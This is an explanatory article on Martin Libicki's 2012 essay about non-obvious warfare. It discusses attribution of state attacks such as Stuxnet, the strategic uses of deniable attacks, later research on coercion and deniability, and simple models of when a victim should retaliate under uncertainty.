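# Martin Libicki's "The Specter of Non-Obvious Warfare" (2012)

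## What is non-obvious warfare, and what makes an attack non-obvious?

Non-obvious warfare is Martin Libicki's term for attacks by states in which the victim cannot be sure who attacked, or whether anyone attacked at all. Libicki, an American defense analyst then at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, set out the idea in the Fall 2012 issue of *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a US Air Force journal. In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, a 2009 RAND monograph for the Air Force, he had examined why threats of retaliation might work less well against computer attacks than against nuclear ones. One difficulty he raised there was the attack with "obvious effect but nonobvious source."

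*The Specter of Non-Obvious Warfare* (Libicki, 2012) defines non-obvious warfare as warfare in which the identity of the warring side, and even the fact of warfare, are "completely ambiguous." The concept extends beyond attacks on computers. Libicki contrasts it with a tank invasion across the German-Polish border, where nobody would need to ask whose tanks they were.

Libicki defines warfare in the second endnote, more narrowly than the title suggests. He limits it to operations that states carry out for political ends, to destroy, corrupt or significantly disrupt the assets or interests of other states, by means that would generally be illegal if anyone but a state used them. He excludes terrorists and criminals acting on their own account because such groups do not always have a "return address" and because the law can reach their members in ways it cannot reach a state. The definition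 also excludes spying, since copying a file does not destroy or disrupt anything, and so it leaves out much of what people commonly call cyber attack.

### Stuxnet

Libicki's leading example is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant relies on centrifuges, cylinders that must spin at a steady, very high speed. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used the security firm Symantec's analysis of the code to work out what the worm did to the centrifuges. In one attack, it ordered the motors to speed up toward 1,410 hertz for fifteen minutes, close to the speed at which the aluminum rotor flies apart. It then waited about 27 days, ordered a 50-minute slowdown, waited again and repeated the cycle. During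 each attack, it switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

These centrifuges suited an attacker who wanted to stay hidden, because they often broke anyway. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, put the normal failure rate at up to ten percent a year. Libicki writes that the Iranians did not know why their equipment was wearing out so fast until the worm was discovered. He puts the damage at a tenth of Iran's enrichment capability, which fits the estimate of Albright and colleagues. They inferred from inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692 installed. They called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" but also considered whether Iran had simply built a bad batch.

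Libicki notes that Iran first issued a denial, then obliquely reversed it two months later. On November 23, 2010, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, was still insisting that his staff had caught the virus before it could do harm. Six days later, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told a press conference that enemies had "succeeded in creating problems for a limited number of our centrifuges." Zetter (2010) reported in *Iran: Computer Malware Sabotaged Uranium Centrifuges* that he blamed Israel and the West but did not name Natanz.

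People suspect a state was behind Stuxnet mainly because of its workmanship. It exploited four "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. It also carried two stolen digital certificates, which made malicious code look like a trusted company's product. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) called it the first malicious program to use four such flaws. Libicki reports that it was generally believed only a state could have managed this. He supposes that Iran, once it knew of the attack, would have concluded that only Israel and the United States had both the motive and the skill. He adds that Russia or China might conceivably have wanted to slow Iran down as well.

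Before Libicki's article appeared, Sanger (2012) reported in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, published in *The New York Times* on June 1, 2012, that the United States and Israel had built the worm together. One of the planners said they expected the Iranians to "blame bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence." The code also sent the control room signals that all was well. Sanger's figures differ from Libicki's. He wrote that an attack weeks after the worm's discovery in the summer of 2010 knocked out nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning. The losses in the inspectors' data came earlier. He also reported that the administration estimated the delay at 18 months to two years, though some experts doubted even that, while Libicki cites intelligence sources who spoke of several years.

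Sanger's sources were anonymous officials, and the US government had never admitted using such weapons. Still, Goldsmith (2012), in *Sanger Attributes Stuxnet to United States and Israel*, judged the same day that the newspaper had attributed the attack "credibly and very publicly." TIME mentioned Sanger's report when it summarized Libicki's article, but Libicki did not mention it and wrote of Israeli authorship only as a supposition. The source of the attribution matters for his argument. It came from people involved in the program, while the specialists who analyzed the code reached no conclusion about who wrote it.

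### Where the doubt comes from

Stuxnet raised several doubts at once that Libicki treats separately. The simplest is doubt about who acted, as when a bomb goes off and everyone agrees that it is an act of war, but no one knows who was responsible.

A victim may also doubt that there was an attack. A satellite that goes silent may have failed by itself, a bank robbery by a politically inclined group may be just a crime, and an intrusion into a network may be espionage. People may also mistake an accident for an attack, because in tense periods they lean toward the hostile explanation. Libicki cites the explosion of the battleship USS *Maine* in 1898, which many Americans blamed on Spain and which later proved to be an accident. In his RAND monograph, he recalled that when an airliner crashed in New York in November 2001, the city reacted for several hours as though terrorists had struck again.

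An attack can also be non-obvious because it is unclear whether a state directed the people who carried it out. Libicki asks how far Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, works for its own ends and how far for Tehran's. He also asks whether the 2007 cyber attack on Estonia counts as a Russian attack, given that Sergei Markov, a member of the Russian parliament from the ruling party, said his own assistant had carried it out. The monograph gives a longer list of people who might be using an address in a government network: staff under orders, a faction that finds its leaders timid, contractors, criminals hoping for favors, and patriots acting unasked.

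Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, an Atlantic Council brief published some months before Libicki's article, proposed a way around this. Healey argued that for policymakers, "who is to blame?" can matter more than "who did it?", and that governments should hold states responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or that their citizens conduct. Libicki similarly allows that a victim may blame a state that could have stopped an attack and refused. Asking who is to blame helps with the patriots and the criminals, but it helps much less when an attacker has routed everything through hijacked machines in a third country, because the territory the attack comes from is then misleading evidence of who is responsible.

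Finally, the victim may be certain who attacked it while the rest of the world is not. It then has to consider that allies and neutral countries may see its retaliation as unprovoked.

### Means, motive and opportunity

In Libicki's account, a victim comes to suspect a particular state by considering, as a detective would, who had the means, motive, and opportunity. Opportunity usually separates obvious from non-obvious warfare, since it tends to take the form of a delivery vehicle that someone can trace, such as a missile or an aircraft. But an attacker who hides the vehicle can still be suspected because of its means and motive.

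Libicki illustrates this with a nuclear bomb in a suitcase, exploding in the United States in about 1962. The blast would destroy the suitcase and leave little forensic evidence. Yet only three other states then had nuclear weapons (the Soviet Union, Britain and France), and only the Soviet Union had a motive. The loss of the suitcase would hardly have reduced American confidence about who was responsible.

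Officials in Washington did worry about this scenario. In a memorandum to the defense secretary, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1968) recalled that a government committee had worked since 1953 on how to guard against smuggled nuclear weapons, and that US intelligence had produced an estimate on the subject in March 1963. They wanted a new estimate because the old studies did not deal with China, which by then had the bomb. Their request shows a limit in Libicki's example, because the inference becomes less reliable as the list of suspects grows, and within six years a second hostile country had joined the list.

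Later research on nuclear terrorism, which does not discuss Libicki, supports the general reasoning for very deadly attacks. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), found that investigators had identified the group behind 97 percent of moderate- and high-fatality terrorist attacks on the soil of the United States or a major ally, and behind 73 percent of high-casualty attacks worldwide. They credit intercepted calls, informers and tips from allies far more than laboratory work. They expect it to be easy to trace a group to its state sponsor, since most groups have only one or two sponsors. The percentages cover only the identification of the group, and attribution became likelier as the death toll rose, so they offer little guidance for an attack that ruins machinery and kills nobody.

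### The eight types

Libicki names eight kinds of warfare that a state could plausibly wage in a non-obvious way. Of these, mines and sabotage have a long history, but attacks on satellites and electronic attacks on nonmilitary targets had not yet mattered strategically when he wrote.

| Type | What hides the attacker | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | No physical residue; traffic runs through innocent machines | Rare skill; motive |
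| Space warfare | Satellites fail on their own, and inspection in orbit is rarely practical | Few states can launch; the US tracks launches and small objects; a blinding laser reveals its position |
| Electronic warfare | Small, generic jammers, planted or scattered | Someone catches the people planting them; the jamming itself soon looks deliberate |
| Drones | A generic or stealthy aircraft; gaps in radar coverage | A crashed drone leads back to its last buyer; few states own armed ones |
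| Special operators, saboteurs, assassins, mines | The team gets away | Capture; a level of skill that few states have |
| Proxy attacks | The tie between group and state is unclear in fact | Captured fighters; a recognizable method |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Small devices, remote detonation, stealthy germs | Revulsion and treaties make it likelier that the trail leads to the source |
| Intelligence support to combat | Shared data is hard to see; denials are routine | Interception; a weak army that suddenly fights too well |

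In several of these entries, whether an attack is non-obvious depends on how many other states could have carried it out. A special operation that leaves no trace takes so much organization that only a few countries can manage one, so a flawless operation casts suspicion on them. Libicki remarks that "perfection may be its own undoing." In 2012, he thought the United States could not carry out a non-obvious drone attack until other countries had armed drones too, because until then everyone would assume that the drone was American.

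With proxies, by contrast, the uncertainty is often real, since a group that receives weapons and an ideology from a state soon develops aims of its own. Libicki gives the example of the Vietcong, which North Vietnam may have founded and sustained, but which had somewhat different priorities. He also lists intelligence support, though he concedes that it is "technically not warfare," and it would not qualify under his own endnote.

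### Cyber attack

Cyber attacks have the largest pool of possible perpetrators. Libicki counts more than 100 countries that had looked into offensive cyber war, in addition to criminal gangs, other non-state groups and lone individuals. Investigators therefore can't rule out many suspects by considering who had the means to carry out an unsophisticated attack.

The technical evidence is thin as well. The data in an attack carries no physical trace of the sender, who is even harder to identify after copying someone else's tools. When an attack succeeds, the system has, almost by definition, failed to distinguish hostile input from harmless input at the time. In a denial-of-service attack, which swamps a site with traffic, most of the messages come from the computers of innocent people whom the attacker has tricked. An investigator who traces an attack backward may arrive at a relay, a hijacked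 machine or a stranger's Wi-Fi connection.

The 2007 attack on Estonia shows the limits of such tracing. In April of that year, the Estonian government moved a Russian war memorial out of central Tallinn, and a flood of traffic hit the country's government and banking sites. Some of it was traced back to the Kremlin. In the RAND monograph, Libicki explains that this did little to establish who was responsible, because the traffic could have started elsewhere and merely passed through, and even if it started in Russia, the government might not have sent it. Russia denied responsibility and did not welcome investigators. Estonia eventually convicted one man, an Estonian of Russian descent, for taking part in the attack.

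Motive can also mislead investigators. If suspicion falls on whoever benefits, an enemy of that state has a reason to stage an attack in its name, especially when the expected retaliation is heavy. Libicki offers some clues, which he calls probabilistic, for telling government hackers from amateurs. Government teams tend to have several new tricks where an amateur has at most one. They work methodically and around the clock, and they know how both the target's computers and its military equipment fail. Large-scale spying can also expose a team's habits, which investigators may recognize in a later attack, though a careful state could use separate teams for spying and sabotage.

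From this, Libicki concluded in 2012 that the difficulties of attribution "may well be inherent to the medium" and were unlikely to ease in coming years, a forecast that later work has tested. In a 2009 monograph, he had argued that networks were becoming more complex and noisier, which makes telltale signals easier to hide, and that states facing punishment would cover their tracks better. These are good reasons to doubt that network data alone will identify an attacker, but weaker reasons to doubt attribution as a whole, because much of the evidence comes from outside the network. The monograph mentions the chance that spies have penetrated the attacking state, and also loose talk, which later revealed who made Stuxnet.

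### How complete is the ambiguity?

The article's opening sentence refers to "completely ambiguous" attacks, which is hard to reconcile with what Libicki writes after going through the eight types. He insists that there is "no such thing as a completely unattributable attack," unless the event looks like a pure accident and the victim is entirely credulous. Every state has enemies or untrustworthy friends, and it will suspect them first when something goes wrong.

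Libicki works with the later statement. His examples depend on it, because the Americans in 1962, Iran, and anyone hit by a drone all have a suspect. The early phase of Stuxnet comes closest to his exception but does not quite meet it. Sanger reports that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage. Their confusion pleased the planners, but they were still somewhat suspicious.

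Libicki writes that non-obviousness "is not an absolute," and he treats attribution as a degree of confidence that almost never falls to zero. An attacker has to estimate whether the victim's confidence will stay below the level at which the victim is prepared to act, and that level depends on the victim and the response. A victim can therefore be sure enough of who was responsible to end a joint research program with them, but not sure enough to start a war.

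## What can a state gain by hiding its attack, and what can it not?

A state that hides its attack gives up anything it could gain only by being known as the attacker. According to Libicki, it therefore cannot achieve conquest or specific coercion (a demand backed by a threat from a known state).

A state would find it hard to take over another country's capital anonymously. A proxy might do it, but a group that holds a capital often stops being a proxy and either becomes a dependent of its sponsor or starts acting independently. A state also can't easily hide its role in defending something, because the defender is almost always the owner.

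Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, two years after the article, comes close to being a counterexample. Troitskiy (2016), in *Negotiation in a Stealth Conflict*, recalls that President Vladimir Putin first suggested that the unmarked soldiers seen there belonged to local "self-defense forces" and had bought their uniforms in military surplus stores. Putin later acknowledged that they were Russian. The denial may have given Russia more time, but Russia annexed the peninsula openly, since a state has to hold conquered territory in its own name.

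Hiding an attack also makes it harder to coerce the victim. Libicki points out that "don't tread on me" does not work unless the victim knows who "me" is. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways*, explain that the target of an unclaimed attack infers what the attacker wants largely from who it thinks the attacker is. It would infer one demand if it suspected Russia and another if it suspected Iran. A target with no idea who attacked it might not know what to concede.

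### Why repetition gives the attacker away

Libicki also rules out any purpose that requires a sustained series of attacks, provided that the victim has some chance of tracing each attack to the attacker and that these chances are at least somewhat independent of one another.

Libicki gives no numbers, but an invented example illustrates his argument. Suppose the victim has probability p of identifying the attacker after any single attack, and the attacks are independent. The attacker escapes identification n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so the victim identifies it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 10 percent, that probability passes one half at the seventh attack and reaches about 65 percent at the tenth.

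Whether a sustained campaign is too risky depends heavily on p, though. An attacker with a 1 percent risk of exposure per attack has about a 10 percent chance of being exposed over ten attacks, and could carry out 68 before exposure became more likely than not. Libicki overstates the case by writing as though any chance above zero were enough to rule out a sustained campaign. A very careful attacker might accept the risk if the campaign were short or the likely gain large.

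The result also changes if the chances of exposure are correlated across attacks. Suppose there is one chance in five that the victim has an informer inside the attacking team. With an informer, the victim has an even chance of identifying the attacker each time, and without one it has no chance. The average risk per attack is still 10 percent, but the risk of exposure over ten attacks is only about 20 percent, because four times out of five there is no informer. In the extreme case, where the victim would identify the attacker either every time or never, the risk stays at 10 percent however long the campaign lasts.

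But repeated attacks can also hurt the attacker, because victims compare one incident with the next. Suppose a victim starts out 10 percent sure of one suspect (odds of 1 to 9), and each attack leaves a separate weak clue that doubles those odds. After one attack, the victim is only 18 percent sure. After five, the odds are 32 to 9 and it is about 78 percent sure, even without a decisive piece of evidence. This version fits Libicki's view of attribution as a degree of confidence better than the formula does, since the formula assumes that the victim either solves a case or learns nothing from it.

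Libicki argues that repetition rules out sustained use of four of his eight types: space warfare, electronic warfare, drones and special operations. He thinks the same argument may rule out cyber warfare, but is less likely to rule out proxy warfare and intelligence support. He does not say whether it applies to weapons of mass destruction.

Libicki treats proxies differently because a victim has to infer their link to a state and can't simply discover it. Every drone flight risks the loss of a drone that someone can trace. With a proxy, the victim may already know which group attacked and doubt only how far a state directs it, and a tenth attack may not reduce that doubt. Cyber attack is harder to classify because a single intrusion can do damage repeatedly, as Stuxnet did until someone found the code, so the risk of exposure is closer to that of one attack than of ten.

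Repeated denials can also hurt the state that makes them. Troitskiy, who was then at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, argues that stealth does a state less long-term harm when the situation is unlikely to recur, and that it works best when the state can quickly create facts on the ground and then protect them. From April 2014, Moscow repeatedly assured the leaders of major NATO countries that it was not involved in the fighting in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. Troitskiy writes that this seriously undermined their trust in Moscow's statements. When Putin later insisted that Russia had no expansionist designs, they did not find him credible, and a compromise limited to Ukraine became harder to reach. Troitskiy still thinks that an open campaign would almost certainly have harmed Russia more.

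### Uses that need no message

Several of the uses Libicki allows for hidden attacks work even if nobody knows who the attacker is. Sabotage is the clearest example, since a delay to Iran's nuclear program benefited Israel whether or not anyone could be certain that Israel had caused it.

Libicki considers most sabotage rather pointless, since states can generally recover even when the damage is permanent. To be worthwhile, sabotage has to be very large or support some other operation. If it supports a military operation, the victim may assume that the saboteurs work for the enemy it is already fighting. Stuxnet made sense to him because some countries badly wanted more time. Sabotage might also push a victim past a tipping point that was already near, but these points are usually visible only in retrospect, so a planner can't count on finding one.

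A hidden attack can also prepare the way for an open one, by weakening the victim or tying up the sensors, weapons and managers it would need against the main attack. If the first attack were obvious, the victim could point its defenses in the right direction, rally other countries or strike back. Secrecy also lets the attacker cancel the rest of the plan if the opening attack achieves too little, and hope to escape punishment. The victim will usually realize who was behind the hidden attack once the open one comes, so the attacker needs the ambiguity to last only until then. This makes such a use less demanding than a long campaign. Libicki adds that the victim could still guess wrong if it has several enemies waiting for signs of weakness.

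A state may instead attack just to find out whether a technique works and how good the victim's defenses are. Libicki thinks this test has a serious drawback if the victim learns about its own weaknesses and corrects them. The danger seems greatest when the technique depends on a flaw that the victim can fix after discovering it, as many cyber attacks do.

A state can also hide its attack to help someone else win a war. Sometimes the helper hides because its attack would be an act of war in its own right. In Libicki's example, Syria attacks Iraq, and if the United States openly struck targets in Syria, Syria would have an excuse to call on its own friends. More often, he thinks, the helper wants to avoid appearing committed. A state that intervenes openly and then leaves early casts doubt on its seriousness and even its trustworthiness, even if it never promised to stay. If it helps secretly,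 it can stop without losing face. Libicki names no drawback here, but his reasoning implies that an ally has less reason to rely on help that its supporter can quietly withdraw, and that help the enemy doesn't notice can't discourage the enemy.

### Uses that depend on what people believe

Hiding an attack can also help the attacker by changing how the victim or the public explains it. In an ordinary war, the story includes both sides, and each has supporters. Libicki argues that when nobody knows the attacker, the story has to be about what the victim did to deserve the attack or why it could not protect itself. The attacker may want this, because a crisis of confidence could weaken the victim, divide its politics or make it more willing to concede.

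Pischedda and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the public would react this way. They asked 402 adults in the United States to read about a fictional terrorist attack that nobody had claimed. In the story, intelligence agencies and the media considered a foreign armed group the probable culprit. The researchers randomly assigned people to read that the attack hit their own country or another one, and kept the evidence the same. People were more likely to blame a culprit with confidence when the attack hit their own country. Anger accounted for part of the difference, since it makes people feel certain and want someone to blame.

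If real publics behave the same way, people in the victim country may turn on a suspect before they turn on their own government. Libicki's mechanism is more likely to work abroad, where observers are less angry and stay in doubt longer. The experiment concerned an armed group rather than a state. It also supplied a likely culprit, so it offers little guidance on attacks that leave the public without a plausible suspect. The researchers expect a meaningful effect outside the laboratory too, because a made-up story arouses much less anger than a real attack would.

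The riskiest use of a hidden attack is to make the victim blame somebody else. Libicki imagines a crisis between Taiwan and China in which Taiwan secretly launches a cyber attack on the United States. If the United States blamed China, it would be more likely to support Taiwan. He also imagines a state that starts a war between two trading partners so that both have to buy from it instead.

If the victim finds out who attacked it, the attacker has needlessly made an enemy of the victim, and perhaps of the country it tried to frame. In the Taiwan example, China is already hostile, so the main danger is that Taiwan would turn the United States against itself during the crisis. Framing another country also requires more than hiding an attack does, since the attacker must both avoid suspicion and direct it at a particular country.

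Finally, Libicki says that a state hiding its attack can still use general coercion, which warns that some conduct will bring harm without saying who will inflict it. The message changes from "if you do this we will do that" to "if you do this then bad things will happen to you." Even this message may point to the attacker, so it helps if someone else sends it. That is easiest when several parties share a grievance. Libicki mentions Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines, which all opposed China's conduct in the South China Sea, and members of a religion who warn others against insulting it.

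General coercion is better at discouraging an action than at prompting one. Libicki explains that parties can agree more easily on what to condemn than on what someone should do. A vague threat also leaves the victim to connect the harm with its own conduct, and a victim that doesn't make the connection has no reason to change course.

### Does coercion need a known author?

Brown and Fazal (2021), in *#SorryNotSorry*, question whether an attacker must choose between naming itself and remaining unknown. States accused of cyber operations typically neither confirm nor deny responsibility, either declining to comment or issuing a "non-denial denial." Brown and Fazal argue that an accused state gains by remaining a suspect. Its rivals may raise their estimate of its cyber capability and resolve, but it avoids the risk of escalation that would come with open admission. Refusing to deny can also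 raise rivals' estimate of its allies' abilities, which strengthens deterrence.

They study accused states, so the pattern does not cover attacks that the victim mistook for a fault or chose to keep quiet about. The habit of silence is also weak evidence that others understand the signal, because governments have other reasons to say nothing. Libicki remarks that "neither confirm nor deny" is standard practice in intelligence work.

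Even if a rival does read the silence as strength, it may fear a state's hacking skills and still not know what that state wants in a given dispute. Brown and Fazal therefore do not refute Libicki on specific coercion. Their argument does not quite fit what he calls general coercion either, because the rival has a particular state in mind. They add that suspicion can be useful to the attacker, whereas Libicki mostly treats it as a danger.

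Troitskiy (2026), in *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas*, comes closer to a real challenge. He defines tacit coercion as covert, plausibly deniable attacks, short of war, that signal to an adversary that it should discreetly adjust its behavior. His examples are Russian sabotage of cables under the Baltic Sea and covert cyber operations. Tacit coercion relies on ambiguity and an implied risk of escalation, rather than the red lines and explicit threats of traditional deterrence. Because there is no open demand, the target can comply without appearing to give in. He also warns that if Western governments too often play down such incidents in public while recognizing the pattern in private, they may make the attacks seem normal and encourage more of them.

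In this account, the target knows who is sending the message. Tacit coercion therefore lacks the unnamed source that defines general coercion, and the target understands who the "me" in Libicki's example is, though only in private. Repetition also helps the attacker here. The pattern that would expose an attacker who wanted to stay unknown lets the target identify the coercer, as long as the proof remains too weak to force a public response. Tacit coercion is thus closer to specific coercion with a public denial attached. It contradicts Libicki only if he meant that a coercer has to identify itself publicly, and his argument requires only that the victim know.

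Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, distinguish uncertainty about who attacked from deniability, which means that the attacker has created the political conditions to deny its part. A victim can be certain who attacked and still face a denial, as with the unmarked soldiers in Ukraine, whose origin was hardly in question. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks can weaken an adversary or signal interests but "often do little on their own to deter or coerce."

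An experiment in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* (Pischedda and Cheon, 2023) supports that doubt. In May 2022, 854 US residents read about a fictional explosion at a NATO base in Poland that sent weapons to Ukraine. All of them read that Putin had warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the shipments continued, and that Russia was the likely culprit, though an accident remained possible. Russia claimed the attack in one version and denied responsibility in the other. Respondents who read the denial were less likely to favor stopping the shipments than those who read the claim.

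The demand was clear in both versions, so confusion about what Russia wanted can't easily explain the difference. Pischedda and Cheon suggest that an attacker who denies an attack may seem to risk little, and so suggest weak resolve. The denial may also make the attacker look deceitful, which gives the target less reason to believe that complying would end the attacks. This goes further than Libicki, because it implies that hiding can weaken a threat even when the target has a good idea who made it.

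Denial did not seem to reduce the danger to the attacker either, since support for an air strike on Russian forces or for war did not differ significantly between the groups. But *Denying the Obvious*, a study of actions that are covert in name only, found that denials did reduce escalation. Neither result settles the question for tacit coercion, because Troitskiy has in mind governments that yield quietly, and a survey of the public can't show how often they do.

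A possible case arose in Belgium in late 2025, when unidentified drones appeared over military bases and airports while Russian officials openly threatened retaliation for an EU plan to lend Ukraine money from frozen Russian assets. *Europe's Strategic Trap* (Iven, Mansfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that the drones led Belgium to block the plan. But it acknowledges that Belgium never officially blamed anyone, that many of the sightings were false alarms, and that the country had its own financial and legal reasons to object. France and Italy opposed the loan on the same grounds, and neither faced drone incursions at the time.

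## How should a victim respond when it cannot be sure who attacked?

Belgium never officially blamed anyone for the drones, and staying silent is easier when a government is unsure who attacked. Libicki writes that not knowing who attacked, or even what happened, gives a government an excuse not to fight when its people want it to redeem the nation's honor by fighting. He compares this with Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons. Everyone knows Israel has them, but if other powerful states in the Middle East acknowledged them, those states would have to explain why they had none.

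Libicki had already described how this excuse can damage a state's credibility in *The Strategic Uses of Ambiguity in Cyberspace* (2011). A state that holds back because it is unsure may not lose stature in its own eyes, since attribution really is difficult. But the attacker and others may decide that it knew who was responsible and was afraid of a full-scale fight. They would then take its threats less seriously, including those outside cyberspace. The damage is greater if the state had publicly promised to retaliate, so Libicki sees some benefit in staying vague about how it would respond. However, vagueness may tempt attackers who would have held back if they had expected punishment.

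Iran had not visibly retaliated for Stuxnet when Libicki wrote the paper, and he thought the ambiguity made its restraint unsurprising. Calling the worm an act of war would also have meant reversing its position after months of silence and denial. Yet he pointed out that Iraq did no more than complain after the 1981 bombing of its Osirak reactor, and that Syria did not respond to the 2007 strike on its suspected nuclear site, although both knew who had attacked them. Iran's restraint is therefore weak evidence that doubt about the attacker holds victims back.

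Most victims just want the attacks to stop. A state can defend itself without knowing who the attacker is, and Libicki expects defense to matter more when a state can rely less on retaliation. He raises no objection to defense, but he doesn't say how much it could achieve.

Libicki is more doubtful about banning the weapons. Attack code is trivial to hide, and defenders need the same technology as attackers. Anyone who can generate radio energy can jam signals, and saboteurs and insurgents use small arms. Treaties already ban land mines and weapons of mass destruction. That leaves antisatellite weapons and drones, but both have legitimate uses in open warfare.

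States might instead agree that covert attack is far worse than open attack, and press any suspected state to let investigators in. Libicki argues that an innocent state should welcome this, because the attackers would then be dangerous criminals on its own soil. But he objects that governments will resist as investigators get closer to their military or intelligence services. They would have good reason to, since a rival could demand more evidence than it needs in order to learn their secrets. The norm is therefore likely to work better against freelancers than against the states it is meant to restrain.

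A victim can also act as if it were certain. Libicki says it then has to consider both the doubts of other countries and whether the accused government believes itself guilty. If a rogue unit carried out the attack, the government may see the retaliation as unprovoked.

### How sure is sure enough?

A victim's response threshold is how confident it must be about who attacked before it acts. Libicki thinks a state may want proof close to the standard of a criminal court before it goes to war, but suspicion alone may be enough for it to drop joint exercises or an agreement to exchange network traffic.

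Libicki says the victim must balance two risks: retaliating against the innocent (a false positive) and doing nothing in the face of aggression (a false negative). He doesn't quantify them, but a simple formula, which is not his, shows how to weigh them. Let p be the victim's confidence that the suspect is guilty, F the harm from a false positive and N the harm from a false negative. The expected harm is (1 − p)F from retaliating and pN from holding back. Retaliation is the better choice when pN exceeds (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p exceeds F / (F + N).

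Suppose a victim is considering an air strike. Bombing an innocent country would do the victim 90 units of harm, and failing to bomb a guilty one would do it 10. The threshold, which is how sure the victim must be before it acts, is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90 percent. Now suppose the victim is considering ending a joint research program. Insulting an innocent partner would do it 1 unit of harm, and continuing to share research with an attacker would do it 3, so the threshold is only 25 percent. A victim that is 60 percent sure should end the program but not launch the air strike.

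Libicki contrasts Belgium, a fairly pacifist country with friendly neighbors and strong alliances, with Israel, which is anxious, well armed and surrounded by potential adversaries. Belgium may want near certainty before responding, while Israel may be "less fussy." Belgium has a high F, because a mistaken strike would probably hit a friend, and a low N, because its neighbors are unlikely to see inaction as an invitation to attack. If its F is 19 times its N, its threshold is 95 percent. Israel has more to fear from leaving an attack unanswered. If its N equals its F, its threshold is 50 percent. But Israel's F may also be large, since striking the wrong neighbor could open another front.

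Libicki adds that Belgium may not react even if it is nearly certain who attacked. This also fits the formula, because if retaliation would achieve nothing even against a guilty state, N is zero and the threshold is 100 percent, which no amount of evidence can reach.

The formula covers one incident and ignores the effect on future attackers. In *Pulling Punches in Cyberspace*, a paper for a workshop on deterring cyber attacks, Libicki argued that if attackers usually escape, the victim may be justified in hitting back hard on the few occasions when it knows who they are. If it can trace one attack in five, for example, the harm from the punishment has to be more than five times what the attacker gains from an attack. He also warned that the attacker might then hit back harder still. A harsher response also does more damage if it hits the wrong country, so unless its benefits grow just as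 fast, the victim needs to be surer who attacked before using it and will use it less often.

### When there are several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem mathematically, with one defender and several potential attackers. It cites Libicki's 2009 monograph but not his article on non-obvious warfare.

In the model, at most one potential attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then receives a signal, which represents all its evidence, such as which systems were hit, where the servers were and how the code was written. The signal may also be that everything looks normal. The defender gains by retaliating against the actual attacker and loses by retaliating against anyone else, so it retaliates when its confidence passes a threshold, as in the formula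 above.

The defender can make three kinds of mistake: raising a false alarm, missing a real attack, or blaming the wrong party. A potential attacker compares its gain with how much attacking raises its risk of retaliation. If the defender is likely to punish it whether or not it attacks, it has little reason to hold back.

The main result is that one attacker's aggression encourages the others. In an invented example, there are two suspects, A and B, and the evidence left by an attack is twice as likely to appear if B did it. If both attack equally often, the defender is 67 percent sure that B is guilty. If A starts attacking four times as often as B, the same evidence leaves the defender 67 percent sure that A is guilty. A defender that retaliates when it is at least 60 percent sure would now retaliate against A, so B can attack more freely. This effect is limited because suspicion is relative,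 and if both suspects doubled their attacks, neither would look less guilty than before.

Baliga and colleagues see this effect in false-flag operations. According to US officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses, when North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. The case shows an attacker using another state's bad reputation as cover, but not that Russia would have attacked less if North Korea had behaved better.

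In the model, better attribution only sometimes strengthens deterrence. Fewer false alarms strengthen it because each remaining alarm is more convincing. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender correctly identifies the new culprits, or if its ability to tell culprits apart stays the same. But the defender does better to miss an attack entirely than to detect it without being sure enough to punish the culprit, because the ambiguous case only makes its evidence against everyone else less clear.

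Detecting more attacks can backfire if the attackers are especially hard to identify. In the article's example, Iran learns to detect Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but they look like Saudi ones. Iran becomes less sure who is behind attacks that look Saudi and stops retaliating for them, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes Iran less sure who is behind attacks that look Israeli, and it stops retaliating for those too. Eventually, Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

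The other is looking for more certainty when the evidence is already good enough to act on. Suppose the United States retaliates for some attacks from North Korean servers, and then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, in a quarter of its attacks. When an apparent attack comes without the code, American officials have more reason to suspect a false alarm. With the article's numbers, their confidence falls from 50 to 40 percent, below their threshold for retaliating. North Korea can take advantage of their hesitation, and its probability of attacking rises from one quarter to one third.

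The model also complicates Libicki's point that mild responses need only mild suspicion. In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but adding a weaker one can undermine it. An unsure defender may use the weaker weapon when it would otherwise have used the stronger one, and attackers expect this. The weaker weapon can still help if the defender uses it to punish attacks that would otherwise have gone unanswered.

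A defender deters more attacks if it can commit to a policy in advance, but the best policy is not harsher in every case. In one example, commitment cuts the probability of an attack from 100 percent to 25 percent. The defender retaliates 75 percent of the time after strong evidence, up from 50 percent, and never after weak evidence, because once the policy deters most attacks, a weak signal is probably a false alarm. This is a reason against holding governments responsible for every cyber attack from their territory, which is a broader version of Healey's proposal.

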